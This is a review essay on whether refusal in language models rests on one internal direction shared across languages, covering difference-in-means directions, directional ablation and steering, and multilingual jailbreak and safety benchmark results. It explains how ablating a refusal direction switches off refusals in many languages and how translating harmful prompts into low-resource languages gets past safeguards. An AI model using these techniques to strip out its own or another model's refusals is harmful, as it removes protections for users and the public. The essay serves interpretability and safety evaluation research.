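# Do refusal and other safety behaviors share one internal feature across languages?

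## The question and the concepts it needs

Companies that release chat models train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon or defrauding a stranger. Much of that safety training is in English, and so were the first collections of test prompts. The models also refuse in other languages, but not equally well. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) put 572 harmful requests to three open models in each of 14 languages and measured the compliance rate, the share of requests a model answered instead of refusing. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 1.9% in English, 3.5% in German, 10.0% in Thai and 82.9% in Yoruba.

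Wang and colleagues also found that a single direction in the model's internal activity, computed from English prompts alone, can switch refusal off in German and Thai as well. This makes it less likely that the model learned refusal separately in each language and learned it badly in Yoruba. The languages seem to share a mechanism but still get very different protection from it. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, disagree on how much the languages share. If refusal rests on one feature that serves every language, a developer who strengthens it in English strengthens it everywhere, and an auditor who finds a behavior gone in English can expect it to be gone in Korean. If it rests on several features, neither the developer nor the auditor can assume that results in English carry over to other languages.

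### Directions, and two ways to intervene on them

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, has 34 layers and a residual stream of 2,560 numbers per token. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next token. Because layers only add to the vector, whatever an early layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

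Many concepts and behaviors appear to correspond to directions in this space. A direction is a vector r of length 1, and the product rᵀx measures how far an activation x extends along it. Cosine similarity measures how far two directions agree: 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular. In 2,560 dimensions two directions picked at random typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size, so even 0.5 is a long way from chance. (Real activations crowd into a part of the space, which raises the baseline somewhat.)

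The usual way to find a direction is difference-in-means. The researcher runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, averages the activations over each set, and subtracts:

r = mean of x over harmful requests − mean of x over harmless requests

and then scales the result to length 1. Whatever the two sets have in common cancels. If every prompt is in German, the German-ness of the text drops out, which will matter below. Whatever differs between the sets stays in, wanted or not, and harmful requests differ from harmless ones in topic and wording as well as in the answer they get.

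Each combination of layer and token position that the researcher considers gives one candidate vector. Wang and colleagues used positions after the end of the user's text, where the chat format inserts the same fixed tokens whatever language the user writes in. They then kept the candidate whose removal lowered refusal the most. They measured this with a refusal score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to typical first words of a refusal, minus the logarithm of the probability of all other words. "Sorry" is one such first word in English, and they had to collect new sets of these words for the other languages.

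With a direction in hand, the researcher can take it out. Directional ablation replaces each activation x by

x' = x − r rᵀx

Here rᵀx is a number that measures how far x extends along r, and multiplying r by that number gives the component to subtract. After the subtraction, rᵀx' is zero and the part of x perpendicular to r is unchanged. Researchers do this at every layer and every token, because a later layer could otherwise add the component back.

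The opposite intervention is addition, a form of steering:

x' = x + αr

Adding the direction at one layer is enough. The number α sets the strength of the addition and has to be chosen separately for each model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 for Gemma 2 9B, 15 for Qwen 7B and 2.5 for Llama 3 8B. Roughly, ablation tests whether the model needs the direction to refuse, and addition tests whether the direction is enough to make it refuse.

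### The refusal direction in English

The idea that refusal depends on one direction dates from June 2024, when Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each model they found a direction that suppressed refusal of harmful requests when ablated and caused refusal of harmless ones when added. The harmful prompts came from English collections (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023), and the harmless ones from Alpaca, an English set of everyday instructions. The result therefore established a single direction for English but left open whether the same holds in other languages.

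*Minionese* (2026), a benchmark study of safety across languages, reviews two findings that complicate this picture even for English. Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can have a cone of directions, each of which can control refusal. That same year, Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for the harmfulness of a request from the direction for refusing it. "The" refusal direction is therefore best taken as shorthand for the strongest one that a given method finds. Two laboratories using different prompts may get somewhat different vectors from the same model in the same language.

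### Where language sits among the layers

Whether one direction can work across many languages depends partly on how the model processes language in general. In the common picture, early layers process the specific words, middle layers work in a space that the languages largely share, and late layers turn the result back into a particular language.

Several kinds of measurement support the idea that a model's middle layers represent different languages in a shared way. *LinguaMap* (2026) compared activations for the same exam questions in English and in five other languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Their cosine similarity rises steeply in the early layers, stays high through the middle and drops at the end. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2025) trained small models from scratch on five languages, with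 the share of English ranging from 90% down to 20%. It then trained a second network to reproduce each model's computations using features that are mostly inactive, and measured how evenly each feature's activity spreads across the languages. The measure is the entropy −Σ p log p, where p is the share of the feature's activity that falls in each language. It is zero for a feature that responds to only one language and highest for one that responds equally to all five. In the 12-layer models, entropy was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the output for every training mixture.

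The same held for a model trained without any English, with the peak in layers 5 and 6. A shared representation can therefore form in the middle layers without English. This counts against the simplest explanation of the English transfer result, which is that the model translates everything into English first and then uses an English mechanism. However, these models are tiny, at 178 million parameters, and an even smaller one with four layers did not show the pattern.

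English has a special place in the larger models. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, looked for passages that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the residual-stream vector at the last prompt token from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time. In Gemma 3 4B, when the successful run was a translation into English, copying the vector at layer 16 switched the output to English, and a vector from an unrelated passage worked equally well. Content began to carry over at layer 17. On a multiple-choice reading test, accuracy rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17 when the vector came from the same question, but stayed near chance when it came from a different one. The model settled on a specific language other than English only around layer 24. Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B followed the same order at somewhat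 different depths.

The least disputed finding is that late layers specialize by language. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, networks that reconstruct an activation from a few active features out of a very large set. Among some two million features in Llama 3.2 1B, they found 540 that are each specific to one of 15 languages. These were mostly in the middle to late layers, while features common to nine or more languages were in the early to middle ones. In *CLaS-Bench* (2026), several measures place the language-specific information of Llama 3.1 8B in layers 16 to 32. Findings about the early layers conflict, since *CLaS-Bench* describes them as language-agnostic and Harrasse and colleagues find them language-specific. Differences in method may explain part of this disagreement,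 because Harrasse and colleagues note that many of their early features track single tokens more than languages as such.

A feature can be shared across languages even if the model's activations still identify the language of the input. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, trained a simple classifier to identify which of 200 languages a sentence was in from the activations of Llama 3.2 1B. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88. Even in layer 8 of 16, at least 98% of Portuguese, Spanish and French sentences were closer to the center of their own language than to that of any other language in which the same sentence appeared. Martins and Dunn conclude that every layer expresses language, though some do so more strongly than others. They tested one small model and averaged over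 all the tokens of a sentence, whereas refusal researchers look at a fixed token after the request. Still, the finding is a reason not to take "language-agnostic" too literally.

It does not rule out a shared refusal direction, however. Write the activation for a harmful request in language L as

x = m + s·r

where m is the average activation for harmless requests in that language, r is the language's refusal direction and s is the distance that a harmful request moves along it. Martins and Dunn show that m differs between languages at every depth. Difference-in-means subtracts m. The dispute is about r and s: whether the step from harmless to harmful points the same way in every language, and whether it is equally long.

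### Four hypotheses

The simplest possibility is that all languages share one direction, with the same r and nearly the same s. This explains why a direction found in English works in German. On its own, it cannot explain why the refusal rate differs in Yoruba, because a model should refuse at the same rate in languages with the same r and s.

One natural revision is to keep the shared direction r but let some languages activate it more weakly, which makes s smaller. Wang and colleagues lean toward this explanation because they found that harmful and harmless requests are less clearly separated outside English. Harrasse and colleagues describe something similar for language ability in general. When they fine-tuned a model to do better in Arabic, Chinese or German, most of the changes were to late-layer features that already existed but had been too weak. They also found that the model receives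 Arabic words in small fragments, so its first layers mainly reassemble them. They did not study refusal, but a harmful request in a language the model processes poorly might plausibly activate the shared mechanism only weakly.

A third view is that the languages share part of the mechanism and each adds a part of its own. Each language's direction is then r = a·u + √(1−a²)·q, where u is a unit vector common to all languages, q is a unit vector specific to that language and perpendicular to u, and a is the length of the common part. If the language-specific parts are also perpendicular to one another, the cosine between any two languages' directions is a², so a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to a common part of length 0.71.

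Finally, each language might have its own mechanism, with directions that are close to perpendicular and perhaps in different layers. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, show the effect of ablating directions that belong to one language. They ablated the two sparse features most specific to a language and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Prediction worsened far more in that language than in the others. However, in some layers of Gemma 2 2B, removing French features also made Spanish prediction considerably worse. In several of these layers, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish.

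The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for two languages, A and B, when the intervention uses only A. "Removal" means training or editing meant to delete the behavior permanently.

| Hypothesis | Ablating A's direction while the model works in B | Adding A's direction in B | Removal in A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | Refusal in B ends, as it does in A | Refusal rises as much as in A for the same α | Nothing remains in B |
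| Shared direction, weaker drive in B | Refusal in B ends, from a lower starting level | Refusal rises, but B needs a larger α | Nothing remains in B |
| Shared part plus language-specific parts | Refusal in B falls, by an amount that depends on the cosine | Refusal rises, by less for each unit of α | B's own part remains and may still work |
| Separate mechanisms | Refusal in B stays as it was | Little or no effect | The behavior is intact in B |

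One clear case of transfer between languages would refute the possibility that each language has a separate mechanism. The other three possibilities are much harder to tell apart, for a geometric reason.

### What an ablation leaves behind

Let the refusal directions of A and B have cosine c. Ablating A's direction turns B's direction into

r_B − c·r_A

The squared length of this vector is 1 − 2c² + c², or 1 − c², so a fraction √(1−c²) of the length remains. That fraction is 0.44 at c = 0.9, which most people would call near-identity, and 0.87 at c = 0.5. It falls below a tenth only when c exceeds 0.995.

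Refusal can still disappear when part of B's direction remains. Suppose that the later layers respond to the extent of the activation along B's direction, and that the model refuses whenever this extent is at least half its normal value. The ablation multiplies the extent by 1 − c², which is 0.19 at c = 0.9 and 0.75 at c = 0.5. Refusal in B therefore stops at c = 0.9 and survives at c = 0.5, with the turning point at about 0.71. An experimenter who records only whether the model refused gets the same result at c = 0.75 as at c = 1, although at c = 0.75 two thirds of the length of B's direction remains. Successful transfer therefore shows that the two directions overlap enough to cross a threshold, but not that they are the same direction.

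A weaker drive makes the test even harder to interpret. If language B starts at 0.6 of the normal extent, just above the threshold of 0.5, ablation with a cosine of only 0.5 lowers it to 0.45, and refusal stops. A poor match can therefore look like a perfect one in the languages where the model refuses least reliably. In some languages, there is also little refusal left to remove. Llama 3.1 8B answers 82.9% of the harmful requests in Yoruba before any intervention, so ablation can raise that rate by at most 17.1 percentage points.

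Steering is even weaker evidence of a shared feature. Adding α times A's direction moves the activation along B's direction by α·c, where c is the cosine between the two. At c = 0.5, doubling α therefore moves the activation as far along B's direction as adding α times B's direction itself. Joad and colleagues found a similar effect among 11 kinds of refusal, apparently all in English, judging by their categories. These included refusals on safety grounds, refusals because the model lacks an ability, and replies that a question is incomplete. The cosines between their directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any one of the 11 directions to Gemma 2 9B made it refuse 92% to 100% of the harmful test requests and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The manner of refusing varied from moral objection to plain confusion.

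The 11 directions had different effects when ablated. On a pool of prompts from all the categories, removing any single category's direction from Gemma 2 9B undid at most 14.1% of the refusals, while removing one direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories undid 81.1%. The gap was smaller in Llama 3 8B (at most 39.1% against 69.5%) and smaller still in Qwen 7B, where one category's direction undid 73.5% and the mixture's undid 87.1%. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues traced the pattern to a core of features that recurs across the categories and a long tail of features that each belong to one or a few. This is the third hypothesis, applied to kinds of refusal instead of languages.

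The toy model reproduces this rather well. With 11 directions, where every pair has a cosine of 0.5, removing one leaves 0.75 of the extent along any other, above the threshold of one half. Averaging all 11 largely cancels the parts unique to each direction. The average has a cosine of 0.74 with each direction, and removing it leaves 0.45, below the threshold. A direction averaged over many languages should have the same advantage over a direction from English alone, if each language's direction combines a shared part with a part of its own.

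## How often models refuse in different languages

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) found that translating harmful prompts into low-resource languages raised the share that got past GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) found that the average rate of unsafe answers rose from about 11% to 55% as the languages became lower-resource. Newer models still show a gap. In *Global Security Blind Spots*, Migone (2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 21.9% to 44.4% of the translated prompts that they had handled safely in English. This measure leaves out the opposite case, also common, in which a model answers a harmful request in English but refuses its translation.

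### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

The largest study of the question is *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026). Zhang, Patel and colleagues tested 16 commercial models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families on MultiJail, a set of 315 English prompts with translations into nine other languages, including Chinese, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They ran most of the models at several settings for how randomly a model picks its words, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language, for a total of 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses.

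A raw failure rate mixes several things. A model may fail on a Swahili prompt because it is lax in general, because the prompt is hard to refuse in any language, because Swahili causes trouble throughout, or because something is odd about that one prompt in Swahili. Zhang and colleagues separated these with item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. The student is a model configuration, the question is a prompt, and a correct answer is a safe response:

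P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0.5 at zero. The model's general robustness is θ, and δ adjusts it for the language. The prompt's hardness in English is β, the extra difficulty of the language is γ, and τ adjusts that difficulty for the particular prompt. The factor α measures how sharply the prompt separates robust models from less robust ones, and it averaged 2.72. At that value, a model whose robustness exceeds the prompt's hardness by 1 responds safely 94% of the time in English. A language difficulty of 0.5 lowers this to 80%, and a prompt-specific adjustment of another 0.5 lowers it to 50%.

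The responses alone don't determine all these values, because raising γ and lowering every τ by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked 40 prompts that seemed to behave alike in every language and kept those prompts' τ values close to zero. They also set all the language terms to zero for English.

As expected, the GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 of the 61 configurations had their highest failure rate in English: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Grok's eight non-reasoning configurations responded unsafely 35.4% of the time in English and 18.8% in Bengali. DeepSeek's overall failure rate was only about 3%, so the order of its languages matters less. On XSafety, a second set of prompts with machine translations, 22 of 53 configurations also failed most in English, including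 eight GPT ones.

Grok might refuse more in Bengali because it does not understand the request. Zhang and colleagues had another model look for replies that showed incomprehension. It found such replies in 2.2% of cases, and excluding them changed the failure rates by less than a percentage point. The check catches only open confusion, so a model that understood just enough of a request to refuse it would still count as refusing properly.

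The reversal is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the weaker-drive hypothesis, which says that models refuse less in languages they process poorly. Zhang and colleagues have no mechanistic explanation for it. Outside English, the model's tendency to give a detailed, helpful answer may weaken faster than its tendency to refuse. Another of their results fits the hypothesis better. The ten responses to a prompt were inconsistent more often in the low-resource languages than in English, as we would expect if requests in these languages fall close to the threshold for refusal.

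Some of the prompt-specific gaps reflect translation errors. Native speakers rated 945 of the translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found noticeable problems in 106, of which 40 were poor or unintelligible. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but six severe mistranslations were among the most extreme cases. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it, and in Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it. In such cases, a model may be right to refuse the English prompt and answer the translation.

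The car question alone accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps. Zhang and colleagues report that the gaps cluster in physical harms such as theft and weapons, but without this question, the mean gap for theft among the 100 largest gaps falls from 4.0 to about 2.1, roughly the figure for discrimination.

### One factor is not one direction

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether a model that refuses one type of harm tends to refuse the others. They used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations among many scores. On MultiJail, which has 18 harm categories, the strongest factor was 7.4 times as large as the next. On XSafety it was 3.3 times as large, just above their cutoff of 3 for treating safety as one-dimensional. They conclude that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism, and they cite the single refusal direction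 of Arditi and colleagues as support.

The single factor does not establish that each model has a single refusal mechanism, because factor analysis describes how models differ from one another, while a direction is something inside one model. If every model had 18 separate refusal mechanisms, one for each category, and companies differed only in how much safety training they did, more training would strengthen all 18. The scores would then rise and fall together across models, and the analysis would return a single factor. Conversely, if each model had one refusal direction but the models differed in which harms they recognized, the analysis would return several factors. A table of refusal rates also could not reveal the 11 refusal directions that Joad and colleagues found within single models. The 61 configurations come from only 16 models by five companies, so the sample is narrower than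 that number suggests.

Even the statistical claim weakens with a broader set of tests. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analyzed eight safety benchmarks and found that one factor explained 47% of the variance between models, while three factors explained 77%. They named these three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated, and the stricter models also refused more harmless requests.

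### Joint tests by government institutes

Zhang and colleagues used existing translations and relied mainly on a language model to judge the answers. Government AI safety institutes have tried to improve on both methods by having native speakers check the prompts and grade the answers. Their international network has run three joint exercises since November 2024, according to the UK AI Security Institute, and the second, in February 2025, was about languages.

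*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of that exercise. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. Annotators rated a response acceptable if it was safe and relevant, whether or not it was a refusal. The report gives average acceptability rates of 85.1% and 73.7% for the two models, without identifying which is which. Every language was within about 10 to 15% of the English result.

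Differences between languages run in opposite directions on different types of prompt, so they partly cancel out in the averages. In Japanese, attempts to override instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time against one model, compared with 26.3% in English. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in the best of the other languages, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. Overall scores in French and English differed by only about one point, but both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on a set of private-information prompts and 8 to 10 points worse on the override attempts.

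If each language simply had its own strength of refusal, the categories should shift together. The evidence that they don't is thin. The private-information set had 36 prompts, so a gap of 6 to 8 points is only two or three answers. Resisting an override is also a different task from refusing a harmful request.

The third exercise, reported in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested two agents that use software tools on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The agents behaved safely in about 46% and 23% of tasks on average. Only one of them behaved more safely in English than in the other languages, and differences between languages were not consistent across types of risk. Technical failures make these results harder to interpret, since the agents also failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks in English.

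### What the percentages count

Reported failure rates for Llama 3.1 8B in Yoruba differ widely, partly because studies define failure differently. Wang and colleagues measured a compliance rate of 82.9%. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, gave the same model 75 harmful prompts in Yoruba and got seven unsafe responses, or 9.3%. The two studies used different prompts, and Gaikwad counted only responses that a safety classifier labeled unsafe, while Wang and colleagues counted everything short of a refusal. A rambling, useless reply can therefore count as compliance in Wang's study and as safe in Gaikwad's. Neither figure is obviously right, and no Yoruba speaker checked Gaikwad's labels.

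*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) lists invalid answers separately, so the size of this effect can be calculated. When Llama 3 8B answered the MultiJail prompts in Swahili, GPT-4o graded 88 responses as safe, 129 as unsafe and 94 as invalid. The failure rate is 41% if invalid answers count as safe, 59% if they are excluded and 72% if they count as compliance. In English, no answers were invalid, so the rate is 3% under all three rules. Among the commercial models that Zhang and colleagues tested, only 0.7% of responses were invalid or missing. The problem is therefore probably worst in small open models, the kind that interpretability researchers mostly study.

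Judges also make errors. Researchers often measure agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues found an average kappa between GPT-5.2 and human graders of 0.96 in English, 0.73 in Bengali and Chinese, and 1 in Swahili. However, they checked only 30 responses per language, and for most languages the graders read the responses through Google Translate. In *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers 12 South Asian languages, bilingual graders agreed with GPT-4o at a kappa of about 0.64.

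In the joint exercise, Vij and colleagues found that the judge disagreed with humans on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Its most common error was accepting a response that opened with a warning but then gave harmful details. On one set of 400 Japanese responses, it accepted 40 of the 81 that humans found unacceptable and never rejected one that humans found acceptable. It also recognized only 67 of the 152 refusals.

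Part of the reason is that refusals take different forms. In Farsi, where a flat no can seem impolite, the models often explained first and declined later, or offered a legal alternative without declining. The judge detected Farsi refusals only when they came at the beginning of the response. The refusal score that Wang and colleagues used to choose their directions has the same weakness, because it depends on the probability of typical first words.

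Models do not always answer in the language of the question. In one of the Japanese tests, 62% of the responses were in English. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42% in Mandarin. A refusal rate "in Cantonese" may therefore measure how often a model refuses when it reads Cantonese but answers in another language.

Even a perfectly translated prompt can be a poor test in a different legal or cultural setting. The Cantonese annotator, who judged responses by Canadian law, noted that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land" no longer described a violation because the copyright had expired in Canada. Native speakers examined 30 flawless translations with extreme gaps for Zhang and colleagues and found some cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, including a Bengali prompt that asked for a person's US Social Security number.

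The language gap remains despite these errors, but they make its size and ranking unreliable. Migone found that degenerate translations could explain some of the shared ordering of languages, although the differences between models remained under every control. Nine of the ten models changed rank when Migone switched among three ways of conditioning on English safety, using the same responses each time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that when commercial products fail outside English, the failure may come from the model, from the separate filters that companies place around it, or from both.

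### Why refusal rates cannot settle the question

Even without these errors, refusal rates could not show whether languages share one refusal mechanism. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), one model refuses 89.5% of harmful requests in English and 22.9% in Swahili. Swahili requests could be weakly triggering a shared direction, or the model could have separate mechanisms, a strong one for English and a weak one for Swahili. The equation of Zhang and colleagues would represent either explanation with the same language terms, γ and δ. Equal refusal rates would not show that the mechanism is shared either, since a model could have two separate mechanisms that work equally well.

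The pattern across prompts looks like better evidence for a single mechanism, though it doesn't rule out separate ones. Zhang and colleagues left out all the data for one language, fitted their equation to the others and predicted the missing responses. Given one safe and one unsafe response, the prediction ranked them correctly 87.5% of the time. So what makes a prompt hard to refuse carries over from one language to another. But that would also happen with two separate mechanisms if developers had trained both on translations of the same examples, or if a request worded innocently in English looks just as innocent in Swahili.

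Separating the two accounts takes an intervention inside the model, such as ablating the English refusal direction while the input is in Swahili.

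## Removing or adding one language's refusal direction in another

Wang and colleagues ran this kind of experiment in 14 languages and presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. They used Google Translate to translate Arditi and colleagues' English prompts into German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Yoruba. The resulting dataset, PolyRefuse, has the same requests in every language, so differences in results between languages can come from the translation but not from harsher requests in one language. When Wang and colleagues translated the prompts back into English and compared their meaning with the originals, Dutch scored 91 out of 100 and Yoruba 72.

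### From prompts to a direction

For each language, they first discarded the harmful prompts with a negative refusal score, which means that typical refusal words have less than half the probability for the first word of the answer. This left only requests that the model was about to refuse. They drew 128 of the remaining harmful prompts, added 128 harmless ones, and computed the candidate vectors from these.

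The researchers used a separate set of 32 harmful prompts to choose between these candidates. They ruled out any vector whose removal changed the probabilities of the first token by a KL divergence of more than 0.2. (KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.) This limit is meant to exclude vectors that stop refusals by damaging the model.

They then ablated the chosen direction while the model answered the 572 test prompts in each language. They used WildGuard, a classifier for the safety of chat answers, to identify refusals. It works in English, so they first translated the other answers back into English.

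### Transfer between languages that the model protects

Removing the English refusal direction raised compliance in all 14 languages and in every model tested, from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on the English requests fell from 99% to 2%, while its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 68.5 to 68.0. Gemma 2 9B answered 57% of the Yoruba requests before the removal and 87% after.

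Wang and colleagues tested refusal directions from German, Chinese and Thai on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and these did at least as well. Removing any one of them raised compliance with harmful requests to around 90% or more in every language in which the model normally refused them. On Gemma, compliance in Yoruba rose from about 58% to over 90%. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also worked in many other languages.

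A Thai refusal direction switches off refusal in English much as an English one does in Thai, so English has no special status as a source. This symmetry doesn't show that refusal is independent of English. If the model converted every request into an English-like form before classifying it, Thai prompts would yield the direction used by that English mechanism, and transfer would be just as symmetrical.

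A compliant answer is not always harmful. In one Korean example, Gemma accepted the request after the ablation but wrote something benign. Wang and colleagues report that such cases are a relatively small fraction of the total. These cases matter more for estimates of danger than for the question of shared refusal, because the model did stop refusing.

The exception was the refusal direction from Yoruba, which transferred poorly to most other languages. It transferred best in Gemma, which refuses more in Yoruba than the other two models do. Wang and colleagues therefore limit their claim of universality to safety-aligned languages, those in which a model reliably refuses.

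### Languages that the model barely protects

Yoruba was the only one of the 14 languages in which these models mostly comply, and one language is weak evidence for a general rule. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, which is close to Russian, Bashkir, a Turkic language with about a million native speakers, and Tajik, a close relative of Persian written in Cyrillic. Ivanova used her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian to check the machine translations. The check is weakest for Bashkir, which is less similar to Turkish than Belarusian is to Russian or Tajik is to Persian.

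Before any intervention, the model complied with 4.9% of the harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. A rate of 92% cannot rise by much, so Ivanova divides the change by the room there was for it:

Δ = (after − before) / (1 − before)

A Δ of 1 means that every remaining refusal disappeared, and a Δ of 0 means that compliance did not change. Removing the English direction in Belarusian raised compliance from 0.247 to 0.998, so Δ is 0.751/0.753, or more than 0.99. Removing the Bashkir direction in Bashkir lowered compliance from 0.879 to 0.722, so Δ is −0.157/0.121, or about −1.3.

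The table shows the compliance rate for each pairing, with Δ in brackets.

| Direction removed | Requests in English | Requests in Belarusian | Requests in Bashkir | Requests in Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% (1.00) | 99.8% (1.00) | 97.7% (0.81) | 99.1% (0.89) |
| Belarusian | 93.2% (0.93) | 95.5% (0.94) | 89.5% (0.13) | 96.5% (0.57) |
| Bashkir | 5.9% (0.01) | 43.9% (0.26) | 72.2% (−1.30) | 84.6% (−0.91) |
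| Tajik | 33.2% (0.30) | 71.9% (0.63) | 88.6% (0.06) | 92.0% (0.00) |

Ivanova's conclusion that the English and Belarusian directions transfer broadly mostly holds. But Ivanova goes too far in concluding that the Tajik direction, like the Bashkir one, fails to control refusal reliably in any language, including its own. Removing the Tajik direction nearly tripled compliance in Belarusian and raised it from 4.9% to 33.2% in English. Its Δ on Belarusian was 0.63, slightly above the Belarusian direction's 0.57 on Tajik, which Ivanova counts as a success.

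### Why the correction is unstable

Δ is divided by the number of prompts the model refused, so a single changed answer has a larger effect in languages where refusals are rare. Out of 572 test prompts, the model refused 544 in English, 69 in Bashkir and 46 in Tajik. One changed answer therefore moves Δ by 0.002 in English and 0.022 in Tajik. The Belarusian direction ended a net nine refusals in Bashkir, and the Tajik direction ended four. Ivanova describes the Belarusian effect as weak but positive and the Tajik one as no transfer, although they differ by only five prompts.

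The paper's confidence intervals for the compliance rates support the same conclusion. For the Belarusian direction in Bashkir, the interval runs from 86.9% to 92.1%. If the baselines are held fixed, Δ ranges from −0.09 to 0.34 in Bashkir and from 0.37 to 0.74 for the same direction in Tajik. The baselines are also uncertain.

Classifier errors also matter more. If WildGuard mistook 5% of the compliant answers in Tajik for refusals, more than half of the 46 refusals would be false. Ablation could not remove these, so even a perfect direction would have a Δ below one half.

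Negative values of Δ are also hard to compare across languages. Δ can never exceed 1, but its lowest possible value is −before/(1 − before), which is −0.05 in English, −7.3 in Bashkir and −11.4 in Tajik. Bashkir's −1.3 therefore represents a fall in compliance of only 16 percentage points, or 18% of the original rate. The fall is not noise, though, because the interval around the new rate, 68.4% to 76.1%, lies well below the old rate.

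### A failed direction or a separate mechanism?

Ivanova describes the Bashkir refusal direction as "too weak or noisy" to control refusal, and does not conclude that each language has a separate mechanism with its own direction. This caution is reasonable because the procedure can only find a refusal direction where there are refusals to average.

The extension of PolyRefuse in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* has 260 harmful training prompts and 39 validation prompts per language. If Ivanova used pools of that size, and the model refused these prompts as rarely as it refused the test prompts, only about 31 Bashkir and 21 Tajik training prompts would have passed the filter, instead of the 128 the recipe calls for. Ivanova would then have chosen among about 240 candidate vectors (48 layers times five token positions) using three to five validation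 prompts. Ivanova does not report how many prompts passed.

Removing the Bashkir vector more than doubled refusals in Bashkir, from 69 to 159. Removing a real Bashkir refusal direction, if one exists, would have ended them. The vector is evidently not that direction, so its failure in English doesn't show what the real one would do there. Removing the English vector ended 56 of the 69 refusals in Bashkir and 41 of the 46 in Tajik. The model's few refusals in these languages seem to depend mostly on the direction found in English.

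The asymmetry supports the same conclusion. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so if the English vector works in Bashkir because the two languages' directions agree, the true Bashkir vector should also work in English. A weak tendency to refuse in Bashkir could explain some of the asymmetry, since even a poorly matched vector can suppress refusals near the threshold, but it cannot explain why the Bashkir vector fails in Bashkir itself.

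The Yoruba results fit this explanation too. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* also counted refusals of harmless requests, using a judge that somewhat overcounts refusals. In Yoruba, Qwen2.5 7B refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones. Llama 3.1 8B refused 20.8% and 9.8%, and Gemma 2 9B refused 66.6% and 30.4%. Subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones isolates refusal only if the model refuses one set much more than the other. In Yoruba, only Gemma comes close to doing so, and the Yoruba direction transferred best in Gemma.

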